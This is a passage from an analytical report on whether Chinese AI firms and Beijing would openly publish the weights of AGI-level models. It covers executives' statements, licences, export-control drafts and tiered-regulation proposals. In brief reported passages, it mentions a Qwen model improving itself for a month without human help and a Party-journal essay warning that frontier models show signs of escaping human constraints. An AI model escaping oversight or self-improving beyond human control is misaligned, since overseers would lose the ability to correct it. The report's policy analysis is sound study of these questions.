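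That line has some weight because Alibaba put it in writing and Wu had the authority to back it. He runs both the group and its cloud division, though he answers to a board in a way that Liang does not. But Qwen is a family of models, and it is unclear which of them the line covers. On the day of the speech, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model yet, and offered it through its API and chat site without publishing the weights, so "open-sourcing Qwen" evidently did not include every Qwen model even then.

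Wu gave dates for his other plans but none for openness. The infrastructure budget ran for three years, and he expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032. He stated no conditions for openness, about safety or anything else. When he asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own, he answered, "We are optimistic about the future." But his reason for openness implies a commercial condition, that it must keep attracting developers, and Alibaba would judge whether that condition was met.

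Developers would have the best grounds for complaint if Alibaba closed its models. Wu opened the speech by thanking them, and he presented openness as being for their benefit. They could move to DeepSeek or another open family and take their cloud spending with them. But Alibaba could probably keep most of them by continuing to publish its smaller models. It would lose much less business by withholding only its most advanced system than by closing everything, and a promise about ASI would have to cover that system.

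### Statements since the speech

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, has made the commercial argument more bluntly than Wu did. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2026, he said companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, and contrasted them with "full-stack" companies that also sell cloud services and applications. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business". He said customers paid to train and run models on Alibaba's machines. Tsai was describing how open models make money now, and he did not discuss more advanced systems.

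Wu returned to Apsara on 22 September 2026 to speak about intelligence as a commodity. He estimated that machines did less than 3% as much thinking as people and would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he named AI models, chips and cloud as the three pillars of this era, but quotes nothing from him about openness. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, calls openness another main theme of the conference, but bases this on Alibaba's release figures rather than anything Wu said.

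That is weak evidence, since reporters choose what to quote and the 2025 speech had only a few sentences on the subject. Still, by then Alibaba was describing its first steps into the third stage. 李 reports that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month improving itself without human help. It set up training runs, made its own data, designed experiments and found its own faults, completing 33 useful rounds. Together with other techniques, this raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index from 40 to 45. Alibaba also planned successors, up to Qwen5, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, as a step "towards ASI". Hu Min (胡敏, 2026), in Leiphone's *云栖大会观察：阿里怎么打下一阶段模型战?*, judged that a model able to build its own successor was still some way off. But Alibaba was already working on self-improving models, and Wu does not appear to have committed to publishing them.

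Alibaba had also reorganised in a way that may weaken the Android logic. In March 2026 it created the Alibaba Token Hub, a division combining model research, the API business and the Qwen applications. TMTPost's columnist describes its job as creating, delivering and applying tokens. A business that rents out servers can profit when a customer runs a free model on them, but one that sells tokens loses a sale when the customer downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. Alibaba also now reports the model lab's and the cloud's results in separate segments, so the cost of giving models away no longer appears next to the cloud revenue meant to recoup it.

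According to a report by 第一财经 (Yicai), *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型*, Wu kept his target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue in 2030, with a profit margin above 20%, on the earnings call of 19 November 2026. He also said that Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on its own chips. The report does not mention openness.

Tsai had spoken about it at length two weeks earlier, at the opening of the 2026 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He said that "only open source can spread" AI (只有开源才能普及), 光明网's *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办* (2026) reports. He said Qwen had more than 470 open models and 4 billion downloads. Europeans had told him they worried about a few companies controlling closed models, and he replied that they could run open ones in their own data centres and keep their data safe. This is a good reason for a European company to choose Qwen, but a company that runs Qwen in its own data centre might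 never rent anything from Alibaba.

In Dubai, Tsai had explained how Alibaba makes money from openness. In Wuzhen, he said openness came from a spirit of Chinese innovation that puts common welfare above self-interest, according to 三言财经's *蔡崇信：AI只有开源开放，才能普惠普及* (2026). He closed by saying Alibaba would "keep to openness and open source, building and sharing together" (坚持开源开放、共建共享). Tsai is Alibaba's chairman, and this is the most explicit pledge from one of its leaders since Wu's speech. But apart from "keep to", the words repeat the official theme of the conference (开源开放 共建共享), so they commit Alibaba to little more than supporting that theme.

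Later that day Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on the Qwen language models, was more specific about the benefits and risks. He said that openness lets people everywhere take part in creating AI, and that small models give university researchers something they can afford to experiment on. *三问AI开放共生* (朱, 2026) reports Liu's view that openness and good governance together would help people reach AGI faster and more safely. Like the pledge Liang reportedly gave investors, this view concerns only how to reach AGI.

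Liu also accepted that open models carry extra risks, including that a release can't be recalled. But he opposed sorting models into tiers and restricting access to the strong ones. According to *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026), he argued that people may be underestimating today's models, because better training techniques could make them much more capable in a few years, and that laws and industry standards would work better than tiers. He may be right that tiers based on current tests would put some models in the wrong place. But if a model can become much more capable after release, that is also a reason to be more careful about publishing it.

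## What the heads of other Chinese AI firms say

Yang Zhilin, the founder and chief executive of Moonshot, argued in early 2024 that a company with a leading model would be unwise to publish it. But in July 2025 Moonshot published Kimi K2, then the largest open-weight model at one trillion parameters, and a year later it published the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) notes that Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, so any account of his reasons has to rely on a few long conversations from 2024 and some shorter remarks from 2026.

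### Closed development as the better route

In a February 2024 interview for Tencent News, Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin, said that open source was behind closed source and that this did not look temporary. The interviewer, Zhang Xiaojun, had asked about using open models, since Google had just released one called Gemma. Moonshot was then concentrating on one product, the Kimi chatbot, whose model was closed. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, includes an English translation of the interview.

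He said that anyone could contribute to traditional open-source software, but that a few organisations still controlled the development of open models. Outsiders could suggest improvements but often lacked the computing power to test them. He expected closed developers to attract the talent and capital, so "in the end, closed source will definitely be better". If he had a leading model today, he said, open-sourcing it would be "most likely unreasonable". Laggards might open-source their models, or release small ones to disrupt the market, because what they gave away was "already worthless".

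Even if Yang is wrong about quality, he may be right about what the leading company should do. A company that does nearly all the work on an open model itself can hire the same people and raise the same money as a closed developer, then publish the weights. DeepSeek has done roughly that, and Liang believes openness helps him keep his researchers. But publishing may cost a company revenue, and the company with the best model has the most revenue to lose.

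Yang gave another reason for staying closed in an interview with Overseas Unicorn, translated in the same collection. He expected user data eventually to improve AI more than further work on the underlying model. He said Midjourney, a closed image generator, was already learning from its users, while Stable Diffusion, an open one, was "in an awkward position" because its users were so dispersed. Someone who runs an open model at home doesn't have to send its developer any data. This reason also applies to AGI, because Yang thought a company that cared too little about its users might never achieve it.

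His remark about leading models applied to "today" and did not mention AGI. But he told Zhang that he expected "some degree of AGI" within three years, and he told Overseas Unicorn that the top model would have a "Superstar premium" for about five years. He expected AGI to become interchangeable, like electricity, only after 50 years. On that timetable, AGI would arrive while the leader still had a lot to lose by publishing its model.

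Yao Shunyu, Tencent's principal AI researcher, described a similar premium in today's market at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation of the summit. Yao said many American professionals will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. If a worker has ten tasks a day, the best model might complete eight or nine and the weaker one five or six. The worker doesn't know in advance which tasks will fail, so the weaker model's work needs far more checking. Yao expected the difference between strong and weaker models to matter more and more to businesses.

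That would support an argument for keeping the best model closed, but Yao did not make that argument. In ChinaTalk's version, he says he had long considered autonomous learning the most important feature of ASI, and he doesn't discuss openness. He is a researcher at Tencent and does not run the company.

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, favored closed models until Baidu released Ernie 4.5 openly in 2025, apparently under competitive pressure. If that was the reason, he could return to closed models if Baidu's rivals did. The release involved commercial models, so it is poor evidence of what Li would do with an AGI.

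### Openness as a challenger's tactic

Moonshot's releases do not necessarily mean that Yang gave up his 2024 argument. He had said that companies that were behind might open their models, and Moonshot was a challenger in 2025. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, a newsletter article from the weeks after K2's release, notes that Moonshot had far less global reach than OpenAI.

The company's strategy had also changed. In November 2024 Yang called user retention its most important task. Late that year, according to AI Proem, he cut back some of his consumer ambitions and moved resources back to model development. This removed part of his reason for keeping its models closed, because a company that relies less on its own app loses less when others run its model.

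By March 2026 Yang was making a positive case for openness. In a keynote at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard. GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reports that he gave the example of hardware makers, who often have to use open models to prove that their products have improved. A chip company can run an open model on its new chip and let customers repeat the test, which it cannot do with a model that runs only on someone else's servers. Moonshot presumably benefits too, since Kimi is cheaper to use on chips tuned to run it.

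Yang also wrote in *Positioning Chinese large models as a foundation for global innovation* that once-niche open-source AI projects were producing new business models and markets. China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, based on an interview at the Zhongguancun Forum, describes leading Chinese developers as trying to change how AI is "built, shared and monetized".

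In 2024 Yang treated publishing a leading model as giving away something valuable. The later argument adds that the publisher benefits when other companies build around its model. This argument applies to models that people can already download, and a company could fully accept it and still keep a much stronger system to itself.

Moonshot has also put conditions on the use of its open-weight models. K2's licence had an attribution clause for large commercial users. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the clause, gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". Individuals and small firms can still use the model freely, but Moonshot can refuse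 a large cloud provider or ask it for a share of the proceeds.

The other condition concerns safety. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company says this reduced the model's hacking skills. The same method would probably work less well on an AGI, because a system that could do most human work would know a lot about programming and could probably reconstruct much of what the developer had left out.

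Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, disputed some people's conclusion that recent open releases showed Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He thought the gap might be widening, because most American models were still closed. "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good," he said at AGI-Next, a summit Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University shortly after listing in Hong Kong. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* describes him as the first at the summit to temper the industry's enthusiasm.

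Tang's point is that a ranking of open models leaves out most of the American competition, so a Chinese company can come top and still be well behind. He was not proposing to close Zhipu's models, and in the same talk he pointed to the many projects it had open-sourced. Liang told investors that Zhipu's openness felt forced. Tang's remark shows that he doubts how much openness has achieved, but in it he does not admit that competitors forced Zhipu to be open.

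He also described a benefit of Zhipu's release of GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Users soon reported that the model could not produce a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt, and Zhipu then collected a large number of realistic programming environments and trained the model in them. Lin Junyang, who was Alibaba's technical lead for Qwen, gave a similar example. Outside developers found that when an image model removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. Lin said his team would never have thought of the problem, which Alibaba worked on in a later version. Customers of a closed service could have reported both faults, so such feedback is a better reason for releasing products early than for publishing weights.

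Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to Chinese AI developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and came away thinking that their reasons for openness were mainly commercial. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models and said Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Graylin does not name these leaders, so readers cannot attribute the statements to particular companies.

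He also found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company that thinks of AGI this way would see it as a better product, and would probably decide whether to publish it as it does with its other products. A tactical commitment to openness is therefore relevant to AGI even when the speaker doesn't mention AGI, but it would last only as long as the tactic worked.

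At AGI-Next, Tang said that computers can store more than people, write more complex logic and search faster, and that combining these abilities might produce a "so-called 'superintelligence'" that exceeds humans in certain areas. This is a much lower bar than Wu's ASI. He hoped that better memory and continual learning could make machines slightly stronger than humans. In ChinaTalk's translation, he does not say whether Zhipu would publish such a machine. The decision would not be his alone, since Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive and the company now has public shareholders.

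### Openness as a principle

Yang comes closest to a principled argument in a podcast he recorded with the investor Cao Xi in about 2024. AI Proem summarises him as saying that AI could let anyone direct a film or compose music, but that if things go wrong, only a few people will control it. He reportedly believed that open source would help decentralise the technology, and that personalised, open models could prevent a dystopia. His argument resembles Liang's worry in 2023 about a few companies controlling AI, and it could apply to AGI at least as well as to a chatbot.

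It seems to conflict with what Yang told Zhang Xiaojun in February 2024, though he could hold both views, since open models might be good for society even if no leading company had a commercial reason to publish one. AI Proem condensed the conversation and paraphrased this part when Moonshot had just become known for an open model, so the newsletter may have made the point stronger than Yang did. In the same podcast he said that "even my views evolve daily", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either statement.

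Yang's other remarks about AGI concern whether to build it. When a journalist asked him in November 2024 about competition with ByteDance's chatbot, he said AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it. He probably would not have said this if his main worry were a few companies controlling AI. At AGI-Next, he quoted a conversation with Kimi to argue that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear should not halt progress. ChinaTalk's short summary of the talk contains nothing about who should be able to download an AGI model.

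In the same talk, Yang said that intelligence is not like electricity, because tokens from different models are not equivalent. In 2024 he had expected AGI to become as interchangeable as electricity, though only in the very long run. If models remain different, the best one will keep its price premium for longer, and its owner will have a stronger commercial reason to withhold it.

Lin gave the most concrete account of openness as a good in itself. He admitted that Alibaba's open releases came about partly "through chance and circumstance". In 2023 a junior colleague wanted to publish a 1.8-billion-parameter model the team had built for its own experiments. Lin thought the model was almost unusable and couldn't see the point of releasing it. The colleague replied that many master's and doctoral students lacked the computing power to experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and that a smaller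 one would help them graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for a size in between, and Qwen grew into a large family of models.

Lin spoke similarly about adding languages. Korean friends told him that Qwen did not understand any Korean, and friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, and he regretted that African languages were still missing. He thought that people who did not aim to "help all of humanity" might do better not to attempt such work.

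This is a good argument for publishing small models, which are the subject of most of Lin's examples. A student who cannot run a model with 7 billion parameters could not run an AGI with several trillion. The student might still benefit if universities or cheap hosting companies ran it, but Lin did not extend his argument that far. As a technical lead, he also had less say over Alibaba's releases than Wu.

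Most of these speakers saw themselves as catching up. Asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic, although Yao thought the probability was quite high. In these statements, none of them described what he would do with a model already ahead of everyone else's. Yang considered that case in 2024 and thought publishing the model would be a mistake.

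Their views also don't establish what Yan Junjie, who runs MiniMax, or the heads of ByteDance and Tencent would do with their best models.

| Speaker | Date | Words or reported position | Models covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | February 2024 | Opening a leading model is "most likely unreasonable" | A leading model "today"; AGI not mentioned | Applies to a company that is ahead |
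| Yang Zhilin | About 2024 | Open source would help decentralise AI (paraphrase) | AI in general | None reported |
| Yang Zhilin | March 2026 | Open models are becoming a new standard (paraphrase) | Current models such as Kimi K2.5 | None reported in the speech; K3's licence restricts large hosting businesses |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Until 2025 | Strongly favoured proprietary models (paraphrase) | Commercial models | Baidu changed course under competition |
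| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026 | "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good" | Current Chinese models; he discussed superintelligence separately | None stated |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | The work should "help all of humanity" | Qwen, with mostly small models as examples | None stated |

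## What Beijing says about releasing the most capable models

A Chinese lab that built the world's best model might not be free to decide whether to publish it. In 2026 the government publicly praised open source, talked privately with companies about limiting the strongest models, and in October proposed export rules that would treat open releases leniently.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) reproduces the English text. In the first of four observations on how countries should develop AI, Xi urged them to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he said AI must be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", and he called for laws, monitoring, early warning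 and emergency response. Near the end he said that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Some of the press took Xi's speech as a pledge to release open-source models. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) described him as vowing to challenge American dominance by doing so. Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, saw a much weaker commitment. The speech mentioned open source in a single line, very similar to one in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Before the speech, he had expected more or stronger endorsements if Beijing were fully set on releasing open-source models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 AI plan, where it meant sharing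 technology in general, not releasing the weights of large language models.

Sheehan was more struck by the old saying that opened Xi's conclusion, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes". He took it to mean that the speech described the current plan, which could change with the technology, though he acknowledged that he might be reading too much into it. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Chinese officials have used "control" to mean state control over technology, the safe running of industrial systems and human control over AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She was not sure that he used the term as AI safety researchers do.

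Xi didn't mention AGI, superintelligence or model weights, and he was addressing all countries, not only Chinese companies. His remark on open source is about as vague as the invented pledge to "always support open source" discussed earlier. A regulator could block one frontier model and still encourage open source by allowing hundreds of smaller ones.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that month is probably better evidence of Beijing's position than Xi's speech. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, ten days after Xi spoke. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company release such a capable model openly (recounted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

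### The Commerce Ministry's talks with companies

Less than two weeks before the speech, Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Over the previous month, the Commerce Ministry had led meetings about the possible limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended.

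Two of the sources said the participants discussed both closed and more open models. The talks also covered the companies' unreleased models. One source said officials also raised the ideas of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups.

Officials were still discussing the scope of any restrictions, which might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. The two government bodies and the three companies did not respond to Reuters, which also could not find out how a restriction would work. That gap is serious for open weights, because a company can refuse foreign customers of its own service but cannot keep a model inside China once anyone can download it.

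Two of the sources said the Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Claude Mythos against China. Anthropic had announced the model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, in April. In June the American government had itself temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. None of this is an argument against open release in particular. A country afraid of another country's cyber model might want strong models of its own, and might also want to keep foreigners from using them.

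### The three tiers and where they came from

Reuters suggested that a meeting of legal experts in May might hint at how restrictions could work. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court had convened a roundtable on the regulation of open-source AI, and an official journal of the court published a summary. Cheung and Wang attribute the three-tier proposal made there to Chen Bing of Nankai University:

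1. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file a notice with the regulator and could then release it openly.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls, and would have to go through a security assessment first.
3. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Any opening would be limited and within a strictly controlled scope.

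The lower two levels differ mainly in whether the state can refuse. A company makes a filing to tell the authorities what it is doing, but an assessment allows them to refuse permission, or to delay it long enough to matter in a market where models become outdated within months.

Accounts of the top level vary slightly. Reuters describes the most sensitive models as barred from public release or restricted to domestic use. Restricting a model to domestic use makes sense if it is closed. But anyone who downloaded an open model's weights without a contract could upload them again abroad, so the restriction would have to mean something like giving the weights to approved Chinese users under contract, which most developers would not call open.

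An AGI would surely count as frontier technology under this scheme, and quite possibly as core technology. The accounts of the proposal don't specify who would sort models into levels or by what test, so a company could not tell in advance which level its next flagship model would be in.

The proposal was one professor's suggestion, not a draft rule. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* called it "one unofficial proposal" and noted that no regulation had been published at the time of writing that summer. A court hosted the discussion, which gives the proposal some standing but doesn't make it the court's policy.

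Still, Cheung and Wang list several prominent scholars who, like Chen, have argued for tiered regulation in recent years. They include Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a list of models that companies may not open-source. It would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiered regulation to the general public.

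### The export draft of October 2026

On 16 October, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They invited comments until 15 November.

The proposed ban includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) also lists large models trained on China's "core data", the most tightly protected class in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Companies could export a second, restricted group of technologies with a licence. This group includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models with more than 2 trillion parameters.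 *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would be restricted whatever their size.

The size threshold falls in the middle of the current Chinese flagships. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below it, while Kimi K3 and the successors Alibaba is planning are above it. So the draft would restrict the largest models, but what happens to a restricted model depends on how the company means to get it abroad. The Commerce Ministry set this out in a question-and-answer statement the same day:

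| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, a website, an app or other online software | Not covered, even for a restricted model |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |
| By downloading the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| On servers abroad, where the risk is relatively controllable, such as the company's own cloud | Automatic licence possible |
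| On other servers abroad | Ordinary export controls |

The ministry said the automatic licence would basically mean 即报即出, roughly "file it and it goes". Its main reasons were support for an "open-source innovation ecosystem" and safety. It warned that attackers could use malware-writing AI against critical infrastructure, and that the technology could endanger national security if non-state actors or "malicious entities" obtained it. It also repeated Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control.

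This is a much gentler treatment of open models than the July reports suggested. A developer might need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's own servers, but it could publish the weights with an automatic licence, and the bank could then download them. This suggests that the ministry mainly wants to keep track of private technology transfers, rather than keep strong models out of foreign hands, and that for now it regards publication as good for China.

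The draft is stricter on prohibited technology. A licence, automatic or otherwise, would presumably not help a company whose export is banned outright, so it matters whether a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware would count as malicious-code technology. The ministry said that most entries carry specific technical criteria, and this entry may well be meant for specialised tools. But an AGI could do the work of a skilled malware author, and a broad reading of the entry would be enough to stop its release.

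While the final catalogue was pending, the ministries also imposed a temporary registration rule that took effect immediately. Anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there must first register the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form seems designed for ordinary deals, since a company that publishes weights has no particular recipient and charges nothing.

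Even so, the rule evidently reaches open releases. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. Foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models for years, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that the company could already operate abroad before it registered. But the word "rights" is new. The state-affiliated account described opening a model as something a company obtains the right to do, whereas before October a lab's leaders could talk about it as their own decision. The two companies had what they needed within six days of the announcement, which fits the ministry's promise of a quick procedure. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights also became public at about that time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export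 Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

### Warnings in November

Two official signals in November were more about safety than exports. On 3 November the planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as iFeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Standards that broad could easily include a test before release.

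The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In July, the day before Xi's speech, the journal had published an essay on human control that Arcesati read as mainly about preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The November essay is much closer to Western safety researchers' concerns.

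An essay in a Party journal does not bind a ministry. Sheehan remarked of Xi's speech that people across the Chinese system use authoritative words to advance their own goals, and the same is probably true of this essay. An official who wanted a security review for frontier models could now cite *Qiushi* on the danger. The essay's concern also applies directly to self-iteration, which both Liang and Wu treat as a goal.

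### Converging on tiers, or undecided?

Two analyses published four days apart in August 2026, before the export draft, differed on where policy was heading. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argued that Beijing "is converging on" tiered governance. Webster argued in Tech Policy Press that the government was embracing open models while giving equal weight to security, and had not decided how to balance the two.

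Both think China gains from open models, and neither expects a general ban. Cheung and Wang describe the gains more fully. China has far less computing power than the United States, and open release lets developers elsewhere help improve its models. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware for models with published weights. Foreign governments that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. Cheung and Wang see no contradiction in a controlling government tolerating open weights, because open weights serve the state's idea of security.

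Their evidence for convergence is weaker, consisting of the scholars, the roundtable, the CCTV account and the July talks. They concede in their conclusion that a tiered system "remains a conversation among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece". That describes an idea gaining support, which is a more modest claim than the one that opens their article.

Webster concludes that officials did not see the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped the companies from publishing the weights, by law or by other means, and did not. This is a fair inference, but it assumes that someone in Beijing weighed each release. Officials might not have reached a view in time, in which case we would learn more from their response to the next release than from the last three.

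Reports from the labs fit Webster's account. In July, within weeks of the Reuters story, unnamed lab leaders told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin suggested that the labs had not yet been informed, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. At least some companies had been informed, since Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance had attended the ministry's meetings. Lab leaders also had reason to sound relaxed to a foreign visitor, because foreign customers provided a growing share of their revenue.

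The October draft supports the explanation that the restriction was narrow, and it partly supports each side in the August debate. Cheung and Wang were right about the structure of the rules. The draft divides AI technology into free, restricted and prohibited exports, and the ministry described its exemptions and automatic licences as reflecting 分级分类 ("tiered and classified") management, a term the scholars had used. But Chen wanted a security assessment before any frontier model was openly released, and the ministry offered an automatic licence instead. For the models most relevant to the leaders' promises, the draft therefore supports Webster's view that officials still found open release acceptable.

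In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), Kendra Schaefer expected Beijing to press its advantage in open models for as long as it could, while possibly tightening controls on new releases and on the distribution of weights. She also predicted in the DigiChina forum that companies would face more capability testing before release. Beijing could easily combine an automatic licence with a mandatory test, and a strict enough test would turn the quick procedure back into Chen's middle tier.

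Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to Graylin's report, thinks there is little incentive for a blanket ban. She also argues that China's commitment to openness covers know-how, infrastructure and other resources as well as weights, so whether future models are open-weight is "almost beside the point". She may well be right about Beijing's thinking, but if openness can mean training courses and shared data centres, the government could withhold the weights of every frontier model and still call its policy open.

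### What would change the policy

Webster considers two risks that might turn officials against open releases. The first is that dissidents would use open models to evade censorship and organise against the Party. He thinks this is unlikely to cause a clampdown. People in China have to identify themselves to get online and use the large platforms, the models have some political discipline trained into their weights, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware. Anyone who managed to run one would still have to reach the public through channels the state watches closely.

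He takes cyberattacks on Chinese interests much more seriously, and says it is "entirely possible" that they would tip the balance towards control. He thought this had not happened by August, and cited an American and British government assessment that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may follow the United States in judging them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

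On this account, the trigger is a certain level of capability, or an attack that shows a model has reached it, whether or not Chinese models have overtaken American ones. The prohibited and restricted cyber entries in the October draft suggest that the ministry was already thinking this way.

Cheung and Wang's explanation for Beijing's support implies several events that could end it, though they don't name one themselves. Open weights would become less useful for offsetting a shortage of computing power as the shortage eases, and less useful for helping Chinese chipmakers once their chips have matured. A new American law that could keep Chinese weights out of the market would also weaken the case for releasing them. Cheung and Wang note that by July people in Washington were discussing banning open models based on their country of origin.

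A senior engineer at Zhipu gave another reason not to worry about releasing the largest models. He or she argued that most people lack the computing power to use them in a way that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models of its own. That argument works only while China is behind. If a Chinese lab built the best model in the world, publishing the weights would give it to the United States, the only rival with enough chips to make the fullest use of it.

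Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from fear of misaligned AI or from a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad. Officials worried mainly about leakage might let a Chinese lab publish an AGI that only matched what American companies were already selling, but would probably object if the Chinese system came first. Officials worried about cyberattacks or loss of control would have reason to object in both cases.

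## Whether releases have matched the statements so far

DeepSeek has published the weights of every main model launched since Liang said in July 2024 that it would not go closed-source. Alibaba has opened hundreds of Qwen models but has usually kept the largest one closed. Moonshot publishes the weights of its flagship models, lately a week or two after it starts selling access to them.

### DeepSeek, model by model

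| Model | Released | Licence | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Yes |
| V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own, which allows commercial use but bars some uses, such as military ones | Yes |
| R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Yes |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | MIT | Yes |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | MIT | Yes |
| V4 | April 2026 | MIT | Yes, including the larger V4-Pro |
| V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | MIT | Yes, but it is a smaller model than V4-Pro |

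DeepSeek's licence terms have become looser over time. AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek V3* calls that model open-source, although the model's licence barred everyone from certain uses. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek has used the MIT licence for everything since R1. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, part of a regular survey of open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) find this notable at a time when other developers are writing their own, more restrictive licences. Moonshot's licence for K3 is an example.

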